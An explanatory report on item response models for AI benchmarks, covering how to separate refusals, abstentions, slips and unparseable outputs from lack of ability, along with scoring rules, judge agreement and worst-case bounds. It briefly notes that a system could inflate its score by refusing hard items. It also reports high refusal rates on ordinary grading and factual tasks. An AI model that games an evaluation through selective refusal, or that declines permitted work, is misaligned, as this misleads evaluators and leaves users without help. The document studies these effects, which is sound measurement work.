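# Item response models that separate refusals and inconsistent answers from lack of ability in AI evaluations

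## What a failed benchmark item can mean, and how item response models work

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from educational and psychological testing. Its models use a record of which test-takers passed which questions to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. Testing agencies use them for large examinations such as the GRE, the American admission test for graduate schools. AI researchers have applied them to benchmarks, where the test-taker is an AI system and each question, prompt or task is an item. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) cites examples of this from 2016 onwards.

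A system can score zero on a benchmark item for several reasons. Suppose the item is a four-option biology question about how a certain virus enters human cells. The system may not know the answer. It may have refused, which means that it declined on grounds of policy or safety, because the question resembles a request for help with a pathogen. It may have abstained, saying that it did not know. It may have slipped, failing an item that it usually gets right, for instance by working out that the answer is C and then printing B. The output may have been unusable because the system hit its length limit before it reached an answer, or because it gave the right answer in a form that the grading script could not match. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a grader that treated "$7.00" and "7" as different answers. The answer key may also be wrong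 and the system's answer right.

Average accuracy, the share of items that a system passes, scores all of these failures as zero. Suppose that on a benchmark of 100 items, one system fails 30 because they are too hard for it. Another system could pass 90, but it refuses 20 of those and gets the remaining ten items wrong. Both score 70%. An evaluator who treated the two as equal would underestimate what the second system could do for a user who gets around its refusals.

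### The response matrix

Item response models start one step before the average, from the response matrix. This is a table with one row for each system and one column for each item, holding a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. A small invented one, with the items in order of difficulty, looks like this:

| System | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
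| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Systems B and C have the same accuracy, 60%. C passes the three easier items and fails the two harder ones, as expected from a system with limited ability. B fails an item that even E passes but solves item 4, which C, D and E all fail, so inability is a poor explanation for B's first zero. A refusal, a slip or an unusable output would explain it better. A wrong answer key would too, but that is less likely because the other four systems' answers matched the key. The matrix doesn't show which of these happened, because each would be recorded as 0.

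Real matrices are larger and messier. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the results of 50 systems on a sample of 100 items, taking the systems from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The raw table looks unstructured, but when its rows and columns are sorted by their totals, the passes are concentrated towards one corner and become rarer towards the opposite one, roughly as in the table above. Land and Bikel worked with an even larger matrix of 114 systems and 20,986 items.

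### From one parameter to four

An item response model replaces each cell of the matrix with a probability. All the versions here use the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its graph is an S-shaped curve, with σ(0) = 0.5.

The simplest version has one parameter per item, the difficulty b, and one per system, the ability θ:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

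In the one-parameter (1PL) model, also called the Rasch model, a system whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes the item half the time. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it passes 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%.

The 1PL has a property that matters for anyone who reports average accuracy. Write y for the 0 or 1 on each item and S for a system's total. The probability of a whole row of the matrix is then proportional to

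exp(θ·S − Σ y·b)

where the constant of proportionality depends on θ and the difficulties but not on the answers. Ability multiplies only the total S, so the total carries all the information about ability that the row contains. Systems B and C therefore get the same estimate. Stanford AIMS Lab draw the practical conclusion that an evaluator should check whether the 1PL fits the data before trusting an average score.

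Even so, the model does distinguish the two rows by their probability. If the five items have difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the term Σ y·b is 0 for B and −3 for C, so B's row is about 20 times less probable than C's (e³ ≈ 20), whatever ability the two systems share. The model can therefore show that B's pattern of failures is unusual while giving B the same ability as C.

The two-parameter model (2PL) lets items differ in discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

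P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

If two systems are one unit of ability apart, the stronger system's odds of passing an item with discrimination a = 2 are about 7.4 times as high as the weaker system's. With a = 0.2 they are only 1.2 times as high, so a result on that item is weak evidence of which system is better. Estimating ability under the 2PL therefore requires a total that weights each pass by the item's discrimination, instead of the plain total.

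Psychometricians disagree about whether to let slopes differ between items. Under the Rasch model, which keeps them equal, a given difference in ability produces the same odds ratio on every item, and some psychometricians hold that only a scale with this property counts as measurement. Others fit whatever curves the data support, and object that discarding items until the slopes agree also discards information about which items discriminate well. The second approach is more practical for ranking systems and spotting odd failures.

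Multiple-choice items need a further parameter, because a system that knows nothing still gets some of them right. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing floor, c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

With four options, the floor c should be near 0.25, though Land and Bikel point out that it can fall below chance when a wrong option systematically attracts systems. The floor also changes the meaning of difficulty. NCME (2025), the American professional body for educational measurement, explains in a teaching module that b now marks the ability at which the probability of a correct answer is (1 + c)/2, instead of one half.

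The four-parameter model (4PL) lowers the top of the curve as well. The item ceiling, d, is the highest probability of success that any system reaches, however able:

P(correct) = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

The ceiling d must be higher than the floor c. Setting d = 1 gives the 3PL, also setting c = 0 gives the 2PL, and then giving every item the same slope gives the 1PL.

Here is one item under all four models, with b = 0.5, a = 1.5, c = 0.25 and d = 0.90. Each model uses only the parameters it has, and the 1PL sets a = 1.

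| Model | Weak system (θ = −1.5) | Middling system (θ = 0.5) | Strong system (θ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2PL | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 3PL | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 4PL | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

In the last cell, a(θ − b) is 1.5 × 2 = 3 and σ(3) is 0.953, so the probability of a correct answer is 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.953 = 0.87. A still stronger system gains almost nothing, since the probability is just under 0.90 at θ = 4.5 and can't exceed 0.90. The strong system has about a 4% chance of failing under the 3PL and a 13% chance under the 4PL, so a failure is much weaker evidence against its ability under the 4PL.

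Published values of a are not always directly comparable, because some papers put a constant of 1.7 in front of a in the formula. This convention brings the logistic curve close to an older one built on the normal distribution. *Gibbs-Slice Sampling Algorithm for Estimating the Four-Parameter Logistic Model* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses it. The item above would have a discrimination of 0.88 in that paper's notation, with the same curve.

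### Where the ceiling came from

The usual reference for the 2PL is the statistician Allan Birnbaum's work in a 1968 textbook on test scores, and Birnbaum also added the floor. Barton and Lord later introduced the ceiling in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (1981), specifically for strong examinees who fail easy items. Zhang and colleagues list anxiety, carelessness, distraction and misreading the question among the reasons a good student might do that.

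In the first test of the 4PL, Barton and Lord compared it with the 3PL on four data sets. According to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021), the test scores came from thousands of students, and Barton and Lord tried ceilings of 0.99 and 0.98. The extra parameter improved the likelihood (the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed answers) in only two of the data sets, and the students' ability estimates hardly changed. Research on the 4PL then stalled for about 25 years.

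That verdict may not fully carry over to AI benchmarks. A ceiling of 0.98 describes a very good student who slips on two items in a hundred, and the ceilings on benchmark items can be far lower. Land and Bikel fitted the 4PL to 19,164 items. The ceiling was above 0.999 for 12,357 of them, about 64%, so the fourth parameter made almost no difference on most items. But the items with wrong answer keys formed a separate group whose ceilings were close to their floors. Land and Bikel say a low ceiling can mean that the key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the item is too hard for even the strongest systems.

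Refusal can produce the same shape, although they do not list it. If the strongest systems decline an item, its curve flattens out below 1, just as it would with a faulty answer key. The nearest human precedent comes from clinical questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues note that people with severe disorders may be reluctant to report their true attitudes and experiences. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) calls this *dissimulation* and lists it with inattention and slipping as a reason for a ceiling below 1.

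However, d does not fit refusals well, because it sets the same ceiling on an item for every system, while some systems refuse a given question and others answer it. A d of 0.6 could describe an item that every strong system fails four times in ten, or one that four in ten strong systems always refuse and the rest always pass. The second case needs a parameter that varies by system.

### Why the ability scale needs an anchor

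All four equations use ability and difficulty only through the difference θ − b. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty moves the strong system above to 102.5 and the item to 100.5, but the difference is still 2, so no prediction changes. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also leaves every probability unchanged. Data cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the evaluator has to choose both. These changes do not affect the floor and the ceiling, which are probabilities.

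Zhang and colleagues describe three common ways to choose:

- Give the abilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
- Make the difficulties sum to zero and the discriminations multiply to one.
- Pick one item and set its difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1.

Land and Bikel use a version of the first, adding a penalty that pulls the mean ability of their 114 systems to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. NCME notes that most difficulties on a scale of this kind fall between −3 and +3 and that abilities outside that range are rare.

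Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) take the third approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their method, which also underlies the capabilities index of the research organisation Epoch AI, treats each benchmark as a single item and fits a 2PL-type curve to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. They anchor the scale on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4 scores 1.60. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that such a score is hard to interpret by itself, and suggest measuring differences against the gap between two familiar systems. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4.

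If the scale is anchored by setting the average system's ability to zero, adding ten stronger systems to the panel lowers the ability estimate of every system already in it, even though those systems haven't changed. Abilities from two separate fits are comparable only if the scales are linked, for example by a shared set of items with the same parameters in both.

### Two assumptions

The equations contain a single θ for each system, so they assume that one trait drives the responses and that a system's level of that trait, together with the item's parameters, determines its chance of success on each item. The trait is whatever the items have in common, which need not be skill. On a safety benchmark, it may be how strictly the system refuses requests.

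Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot capture everything a system can do. In their results, Claude systems did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark with images. Gemini systems did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. Two equally skilled systems can also differ in their tendency to refuse. In a model with only one trait, the resulting failures usually lower the system's estimated ability or raise the item's estimated difficulty.

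The other assumption is local independence: among systems of the same ability, passing one item makes passing another neither more nor less likely. Across all systems, results on different items do of course go together, because able systems pass more of everything. The assumption is that ability accounts for the whole of that connection. It allows the evaluator to obtain the probability of a row by multiplying the probabilities of its cells, as the 1PL formula above already did:

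P(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) = P(y₁ | θ) × … × P(yₙ | θ)

Benchmarks can easily violate the assumption that a system's answers are independent given its ability. Stanford AIMS Lab mentions items that share a reading passage or a prompt template. If a system misreads the passage, it may fail all five questions on it, and multiplying the item probabilities then counts one mistake as five separate pieces of evidence. This makes the ability estimate too low and its error bar too narrow. Refusals cause much the same problem when a system declines every question that mentions a pathogen. An evaluator can look for such clusters by subtracting the item response model's predicted probabilities from the actual results and checking whether the differences still correlate between pairs of items.

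## Recording refusals, wrong answers and unusable outputs separately

A response matrix records every failure as 0, so the evaluator should note the reason for each failure before fitting a model. The reason is usually clear from the response.

### Coding each response

For every call to a system, the evaluator saves the exact prompt, the full response and the code with which the provider's interface explains why the response ended. Each response then gets one of seven outcomes:

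| Outcome | When to assign it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by an outside filter | The provider's code shows that a filter around the system stopped the call | Keep the code |
| Cut off | The response reached the length limit before a final answer | Run it again with a higher limit |
| Refusal | The system declines on grounds of policy or safety | Keep the stated reason |
| Abstention | The system declines because it does not know or lacks information | Keep the stated reason |
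| Unparseable | The response is complete, but neither the script nor a reader can find an answer or a refusal in it | Keep the raw text |
| Attempted and wrong | The system commits to an answer that differs from the key | Keep the answer, in case the key is wrong |
| Correct | The answer matches the key | |

Mixed responses combine refusal wording with a real attempt to answer. If a system writes that it can't give medical advice and then picks option C, the evaluator grades C as usual and separately flags the response as mixed.

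Providers use different codes for a declined call. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 AI judges, systems that grade or compare texts. It lists "refusal" as Anthropic's code, "content_filter" as the code in interfaces that follow OpenAI's format, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" as Google's. A script that recognises only one of these codes would report a refusal rate of zero for every other provider. The paper's refusal category covers whatever the provider flags, so it does not separate a system that declines from a filter that stops it. An unflagged refusal in ordinary text would fall under malformed output. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator needs both the code and the text.

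Length limits can also create false failures. If a system starts with a preamble and reaches the limit before it finishes, a script may treat the incomplete text as its answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave every judge the same limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for this reason. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, allowed 2,048 tokens and retried a cut-off response once with 4,096. The limit and the retry should be the same for all systems.

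The share of unparseable outputs depends partly on the prompt. In *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, gave malformed output in 32.7% of calls under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other, probably because some wordings did not require a one-word answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues never assign such an output the nearest valid label.

### A worked scheme from visual questions

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, used a scheme of this kind on 900 questions that the accompanying image cannot answer, for instance because the question has a false premise. An AI judge gave each response one of four labels: an attempted answer, an evidence-based refusal (the image does not show enough), a safety-based refusal, or a generic refusal with no clear reason. A response could also be flagged as mixed, in addition to its label. InternVL3-2B,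 a small model that takes images and text, gave 775 attempted answers, 77 evidence-based refusals, 48 generic refusals and no safety-based refusals. Sixteen of its responses were flagged as mixed.

Evidence-based refusals are abstentions as defined here. Generic refusals fit neither definition because the system gives no reason. An evaluator can keep them as a subtype and check whether moving them from one group to the other changes the results. For a capability benchmark, the scheme also needs to split attempts into right and wrong. Suresh and colleagues didn't need this split because none of the 900 questions has an answer that the image supports.

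Labelling every response can reveal changes that a total refusal rate hides. When Suresh and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse only harmful requests, its refusal rate fell by 1.6 percentage points, but 21.8% of its responses changed label. Of all responses, 6.3% went from an attempt to a refusal and 7.9% from a refusal to an attempt, while the rest of the changes were only in the kind of refusal. Placing an instruction after rather than before the question also switched between 13.7% and 23.6% of items from answer to refusal or back, depending on the system and the instruction. Refusal rates from two evaluations are therefore comparable only if the prompts match.

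Mixed responses made up 0.8% to 9.1% of responses, depending on the instructions, and up to 33.2% in systems given extra training to refuse unanswerable questions. Suresh and colleagues repeated their comparisons without the mixed responses, and the main results held. But when a third of responses are mixed, the refusal rate depends heavily on how the judge classifies them.

### Checking the labels of an AI judge

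Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so evaluators often use an AI judge to label them, and the judge needs a written definition of refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita count a response as a refusal if it contains a sentence in which the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. This includes responses that refuse and then provide the requested content. It excludes warnings and silent changes of subject, so on a capability benchmark a silent change of subject would be counted as a wrong answer. Suresh and colleagues define an attempted answer to include responses with refusal language, so the same mixed response could be a refusal in one study and an attempt in the other. Evaluators who flag mixed responses can convert between the two definitions.

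The simplest check is whether judges agree with themselves and with each other. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita ran judges from three developers twice each on responses from one system. The agreement was at least 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected if the judges labelled independently at their usual rates.

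Agreement can be much lower on factual questions. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, had two AI graders sort 784 answers from a small system, Qwen3-1.7B, into correct, wrong and refusal. The graders, Qwen3-1.7B itself and a Google system with web search, agreed on 87.0% of the answers, against 40.9% expected by chance, so κ = (0.870 − 0.409)/(1 − 0.409) = 0.78. Many of the disagreements were about refusals. Qwen3-1.7B labelled 147 answers as refusals, and the Google system labelled 38 of those wrong. The Google system also labelled some other answers as refusals, which brought its total to 121. One answer that Qwen3-1.7B labelled a refusal, "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury", could be read as a remark about the system's knowledge cutoff, but it is also false.

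A small check can miss disagreement on this scale. In Kazei's study, a third AI grader matched Qwen3-1.7B's labels on all 30 sampled answers, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 10%.

AI judges can also make the same mistake, so some checks have to use human labels. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita compared seven automatic classifiers with human labels on 2,250 responses. The best, GuardReasoner-8B, matched the human label 95.1% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 97.9% of the time. The classifier identified 95.9% of refusals and correctly labeled 94.2% of the other responses as non-refusals.

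Even with those figures, the classifier could be inadequate for a benchmark with few refusals. If a system gave 1,000 responses and 20 were refusals, the classifier would find 19 of them but also flag about 57 ordinary answers, so three quarters of the responses it flagged would not be refusals. The 2,250 responses came from XSTest, a benchmark with many safe prompts that look unsafe, and the classifier may make fewer false alarms on other prompts, such as mathematics problems. The evaluator can check by reading a sample of flagged and unflagged responses from each system on the benchmark being used.

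### How far refusal rates differ between systems

The treatment of refusals can affect rankings because, as the available evidence suggests, some systems refuse more often than others. In one *JudgeSense* task, the judge picks which of two passages from a collection of medical texts about COVID-19 is more relevant to a query. On identical prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the calls, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. All three are Anthropic systems, so a system's developer is a poor guide to how often it refuses.

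Bellibatlu and colleagues break down 1,000 calls to Sonnet into 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed responses. Counting refusals as malformed responses would give a format failure rate of 41.7%. Among the 751 calls that Sonnet did not refuse, the rate was 22.4%, which is still high.

Kazei found an even wider gap on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9% of them and Qwen3-1.7B declined 1.7% (39 of 2,264). The Llama figure comes from one sample of 800 questions and the Qwen figure pools three samples drawn in the same way, so the item sets were not quite identical. On TriviaQA, another factual benchmark, the rates were 31.5% and 1.2%. Kazei calls these responses refusals, but most would probably count as abstentions here, since factual questions seldom give a system a safety reason to decline.

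On Kazei's 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B got 30.0% right and Llama 3.2 3B got 30.6%. If the evaluator leaves out the questions each model declined, Qwen's accuracy rises to 36.9% (235 of 637). Llama declined at least 475 questions and got 240 right, so its accuracy rises to at least 77%.

These systems are small and were tested on factual questions, and the *JudgeSense* task is grading. There are few counts of safety refusals on ordinary capability benchmarks.

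### Three scoring rules

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, take a benchmark of 200 items. They are unrelated to the systems in the earlier five-item matrix. System A attempts every item, and System B refuses 60.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 120 | 105 |
| Attempted and wrong | 80 | 35 |
| Refusal | 0 | 60 |
| Score if refusals count as failures | 60% | 52.5% |
| Score if the evaluator drops refusals | 60% | 75% |

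The ranking of A and B depends on how the evaluator scores refusals. If refusals count as failures, B gets a 0 on each of the 60 items it refused, and A ranks higher. This is the right rule for estimating how often an ordinary user gets a correct answer, but it measures B's ability poorly because it counts every refused item as one B would have failed.

If the evaluator drops refusals, those cells stay blank and B's score is 105 out of 140, or 75%. B now leads by 15 points. Under this rule, a system can raise its score by refusing the items it finds hard. A system that answered only the ten items it was most likely to get right could score 100%.

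The third rule treats refusal as a separate outcome. The evaluator reports that B refuses 30% of items and gets 75% of its attempts right, and records refusals in a second matrix, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other response. The section "Modelling refusal and ability as two separate traits" explains how statistical models can use that matrix. But the evaluator can't simply add "refused" as another answer category in an existing score. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure how often a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings, and they point out that if refusal counted as a verdict, a judge that refused everything would score as perfectly consistent.

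The evaluator can also apply any of the three rules to abstentions and outside blocks. Outputs that remain unparseable are different because the system did complete a response. Bellibatlu and colleagues count these outputs against the judge but remove refusals from the score. Counting unparseable outputs as failures is also reasonable on a capability benchmark, provided the evaluator reports how many there were.

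### Missing not at random

The first two rules amount to different guesses about the 60 answers that B did not give. Let q be the share of them that B would have got right. Its score on all 200 items would then be

(105 + 60q)/200 = 0.525 + 0.3q

Counting refusals as failures sets q = 0. Dropping them gives the same result as setting q = 0.75, which assumes that B would do as well on the refused items as on the ones it answered. B ties with A at q = 0.25, the expected score from random guessing on four-option questions.

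Statisticians call data missing at random if, after accounting for what the evaluator has recorded, whether a value is missing does not depend on what the value would have been. Refusals often break this condition, which makes the data missing not at random. Bellibatlu and colleagues say this is true of their missing verdicts, and warn that sensitive topics are the most likely to drop out.

Dropping refused items can bias a system's score in either direction. A system that refuses when it has low confidence refuses its hardest items, so dropping them makes its score too high. A system that refuses every question containing the word "pathogen" may refuse many easy textbook questions, and dropping those would make its score too low.

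Kazei's results are a clear example of the first kind. All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on questions about events after its training cutoff, where it got only 19.5% right, against 47.3% on earlier events. For 30 of the refused questions, Kazei altered the model's internal state just before its first word to steer it away from refusing. It then gave 23 wrong answers and still refused five times, leaving two correct answers. The same change left 93% of a sample of its correct answers intact, so it probably did not cause the errors. If the rate of two in 30 held for all 147 refusals, Qwen's score on the whole set would be about 31%. That is close to the 30.0% it gets when refusals count as failures, compared with 36.9% when they are dropped. No comparable result is available for safety refusals on capability items, and they may well behave differently.

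An item response model handles blank cells better than a raw percentage because it accounts for the difficulty of the answered items. If B refuses items that most systems fail, the model gives B a lower ability estimate than it would for 75% on the full set. This correction fails when B's refusals depend on what B in particular knows. For example, two items may be equally difficult for the other systems, but B may refuse only the one it would have got wrong.

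### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who has no evidence about q can report the full range of possible scores. B would score 105/200 = 52.5% if it failed all 60 refused items and 165/200 = 82.5% if it passed them all. These bounds require no assumption about why B refused, and the distance between them always equals the refusal rate, here 30 percentage points. A's 60% lies within the range, so the results do not show which system would score higher if both answered every item. The bounds do not account for sampling error.

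Bellibatlu and colleagues report bounds of this kind for Sonnet on the relevance task, though for agreement between two wordings rather than accuracy. Refusals left 130 of 500 pairs without a verdict on at least one side, so the agreement could lie anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746.

They also compared the three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings, and the estimates moved by less than 0.01. In the invented example, this would mean scoring A on only the 140 items that B answered, where A's accuracy may differ from 60%. This is fair to both systems, but it covers only those 140 items and does not narrow B's bounds on the full benchmark.

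## How a guessing floor and an item ceiling change an ability estimate

When an evaluator scores a refusal as a failure, the item's floor and ceiling affect how much that refusal lowers the system's estimated ability. The calculations below keep the item parameters fixed, so only the ability estimate changes. In a full fit, the difficulties and discriminations would change too.

### The pull of a single response

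A common way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which picks the ability at which the system's actual row of passes and failures is most probable. The calculation uses the logarithm of that probability because it turns the product over items into a sum. Each response then adds its own slope to the total:

slope = (y − P)·P′ / (P(1 − P))

Here y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, P is the probability of a pass, and P′ is the rate at which P rises with ability. A response pulls the estimate up if its slope is positive and down if its slope is negative. The estimate is the ability at which the slopes for all the responses add up to zero.

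Under the 2PL, the formula simplifies to a(y − P). If a strong system attempts an easy item with a = 1.5 and θ − b = 3, its chance of passing is σ(4.5) = 0.989. If it fails, the pull is 1.5 × (0 − 0.989) = −1.48, close to the limit of −1.5 for any failure on this item.

With a ceiling d and no floor, the pull of a failure becomes

−a·d·σ(1 − σ) / (1 − dσ)

where σ stands for σ(a(θ − b)). For d = 0.9, this is −0.0147/0.110 = −0.13, about a tenth as strong. Without the ceiling, the failure had a probability of 1.1%, and a lower ability would make it much more likely. With the ceiling, even the strongest system imaginable fails the item 10% of the time, so the failure says little about ability.

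The table gives the pull of a failure for other gaps between ability and difficulty, again with a = 1.5.

| θ − b | No ceiling | Ceiling 0.98 | Ceiling 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.72 | −0.61 |
| 1 | −1.23 | −1.10 | −0.76 |
| 2 | −1.43 | −1.00 | −0.43 |
| 3 | −1.48 | −0.52 | −0.13 |
| 4 | −1.50 | −0.16 | −0.03 |

Without a ceiling, a failure lowers the ability estimate more the easier the item is for the system. With a ceiling, the effect is largest when the item is moderately below the system's level, and it fades for easier items. A ceiling therefore discounts failures on items far below the system's level and makes much less difference to failures on items near it.

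A floor similarly reduces the pull of lucky passes. If a weak system passes a hard item, with θ − b = −3, the pull is +1.48 under the 2PL. With a floor of 0.25, the system has a 25.8% chance of passing, nearly all of it from guessing, and the pull is +0.05. A floor alone does not change the pull of a failure, nor does a ceiling alone change the pull of a pass.

Multiplying a pull by the square of the estimate's standard error gives the approximate change in the ability estimate. If the standard error is 0.3, the missed easy item lowers the estimate by about 0.13 under the 2PL and by about 0.01 with the ceiling of 0.9. This approximation works for one or two surprising responses but not for a long run of them.

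### How the pulls add up

The 1PL gave systems B and C from the five-item matrix the same ability, although B had failed the easiest item. If the difficulties run from −2 to 2, that ability is 0.59. If every item also has a ceiling of 0.9, C's estimate rises slightly, to 0.71, but B's rises to 1.74, close to the 1.89 the 1PL would give B if the evaluator deleted that failure. Five items are far too few for a real estimate, and one failure would matter much less on a longer test.

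Adding only a floor can make a missed easy item lower the ability estimate more, and it can make a lucky pass on a hard item raise it less. Jian and colleagues illustrate the effect of a floor with ten items and some fictitious students. A student who passes the five easiest items and fails the rest gets an ability of 0.06 under the 2PL. Another student does the same but also passes the hardest item, probably by guessing, and gets 0.76. With a floor of 0.20 on every item, the two estimates are −0.22 and −0.08, so the lucky pass raises the estimate by 0.14 instead of 0.70.

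A third student passes the same items as the first except the easiest one. That failure lowers the estimate by 0.82, to −0.76, under the 2PL and by 1.42, to −1.64, with the floor. The drop is larger with the floor because the passes that offset the failure count for less, while the failure counts as much as before. Zhang and colleagues cite research that found the same problem in adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers. In that research, the 3PL could severely penalise a strong examinee for one careless error on an easy item. An evaluator who gives a multiple-choice benchmark a floor but no ceiling should expect the same penalty for refusals on easy items.

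A ceiling of 0.95 removes much of the penalty. With it, Jian and colleagues estimate the third student's ability at −0.19. However, the estimate comes to about −0.68 with the parameters they state, so their example probably overstates how much the ceiling helps.

### What refusals and slips do to the curve

Refusals and slips both lower the ceiling, but they affect the floor differently. The formulas in this part were derived for this report from simple assumptions, not taken from published work, and they still need testing on AI data.

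Suppose every system refuses an item at the same rate r, whether or not it knows the answer, and the evaluator scores refusals as failures. A system can then pass only in the remaining share of cases, 1 − r, where it follows the 3PL:

P = (1 − r)·[c + (1 − c)σ]

The ceiling falls from 1 to 1 − r and the floor from c to (1 − r)c. The difficulty and discrimination do not change.

Now suppose instead that systems never refuse but slip at rate s on answers they know. Read σ as the probability that the system knows the answer. If it knows, it passes with probability 1 − s, and if it does not, it guesses and passes with probability c:

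P = (1 − s)σ + c(1 − σ) = c + (1 − s − c)σ

A slip rate of s lowers the ceiling to 1 − s and leaves the floor at c. Zhang and colleagues write the 4PL in this form, with the slip rate as a parameter instead of the ceiling.

Abstention lowers only the floor. If a system that does not know the answer says so at rate u instead of guessing, then P = σ + (1 − u)c(1 − σ). The floor is (1 − u)c and the ceiling stays at 1. For a four-option item and a rate of 20%, the results are:

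| What happens | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither refusals, slips nor abstentions | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Systems refuse 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Systems slip on 20% of the answers they know | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Systems abstain on 20% of the answers they do not know | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A floor below chance is therefore a possible sign of refusal, especially when the ceiling is also low, but it is hard to detect. On an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a strong system (θ = 2.5) passes 77% of the time whether the cause is refusals or slips. The pass rates differ noticeably only for weak systems. At θ = −1.5, the rate is 23% with refusals and 28% with slips. For the difference between a floor of 0.20 and one of 0.25 to be twice its standard error, an evaluator needs about 300 responses from very weak systems. A single run of about a hundred systems yields too few for one item, so the evaluator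 would have to pool similar items or repeat runs.

Floors also fall for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as an attractive wrong option. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010) reports a floor of 0 for one item on a physics test about force and motion, meaning that the weakest students almost never got it right. The paper suggests that an attractive wrong option drew them away from the correct answer.

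Other influences can raise the floor and hide the effect of refusals. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) cautions against reading an AI system's floor as random guessing, because it may also come from memorised items, a preference for certain answers, or the way the prompt is written. The paper compared fits with and without a floor, and found that including one improved the ability estimates throughout on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, but not uniformly on other benchmarks.

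The refusal formula also holds only if weak and strong systems refuse equally often. If only the strong ones refuse, the ceiling falls and the floor stays at c, as with slips. If refusal keeps increasing with ability, the curve may rise and then fall, a shape the 4PL cannot reproduce. Evaluators who have labelled their responses can avoid much of this guesswork by counting the refusals on the item. They need the labels anyway to rule out a wrong answer key, which can also lower the ceiling (see "Telling a refused item from a faulty one").

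### One ceiling for every system

Because all systems share an item's ceiling, the 4PL cannot represent one system's habit of refusing, and the resulting error can be large.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, all with a = 1.5 and b = 0. A system with an ability of 3 refuses 20 of them and passes the other 80. If refusals are scored as failures and the model has no ceilings, the system's estimated ability is 0.92, the level at which a system passes 80% of such items. If the other strong systems answer these items and fail only about 2% of the time, the fitted ceilings will be near 0.98. This raises the refusing system's estimate to 0.99, which is still two units too low. A ceiling of 0.98 cuts the pull of one failure by about two thirds when the ability estimate is 3 units above the item's difficulty. But the 20 failures together lower the estimate to about 1 unit above the difficulty, where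 the ceiling makes little difference.

The opposite error occurs on an item that many systems refuse, such as the earlier example in which four in ten strong systems always declined and the ceiling was 0.6. If another strong system attempts the item and gets it wrong, that is evidence against its ability. At a gap of 3, the pull would be −1.48 without a ceiling, but the other systems' refusals lower the ceiling to 0.6 and shrink the pull to −0.02, so the mistake hardly affects the system's score.

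Psychometricians made the same objection to the floor. Benjamin Wright, a leading advocate of the Rasch model, complained in *A Critique of 3-PL IRT Estimation* (1995) that the 3PL forces guessing parameters on everyone "whether they guess or not". He preferred to look for the few people whose lucky guesses stand out. According to Jian and colleagues, Mislevy and Bock argued similarly in 1982 that a shared floor gives too little credit to people who do not guess.

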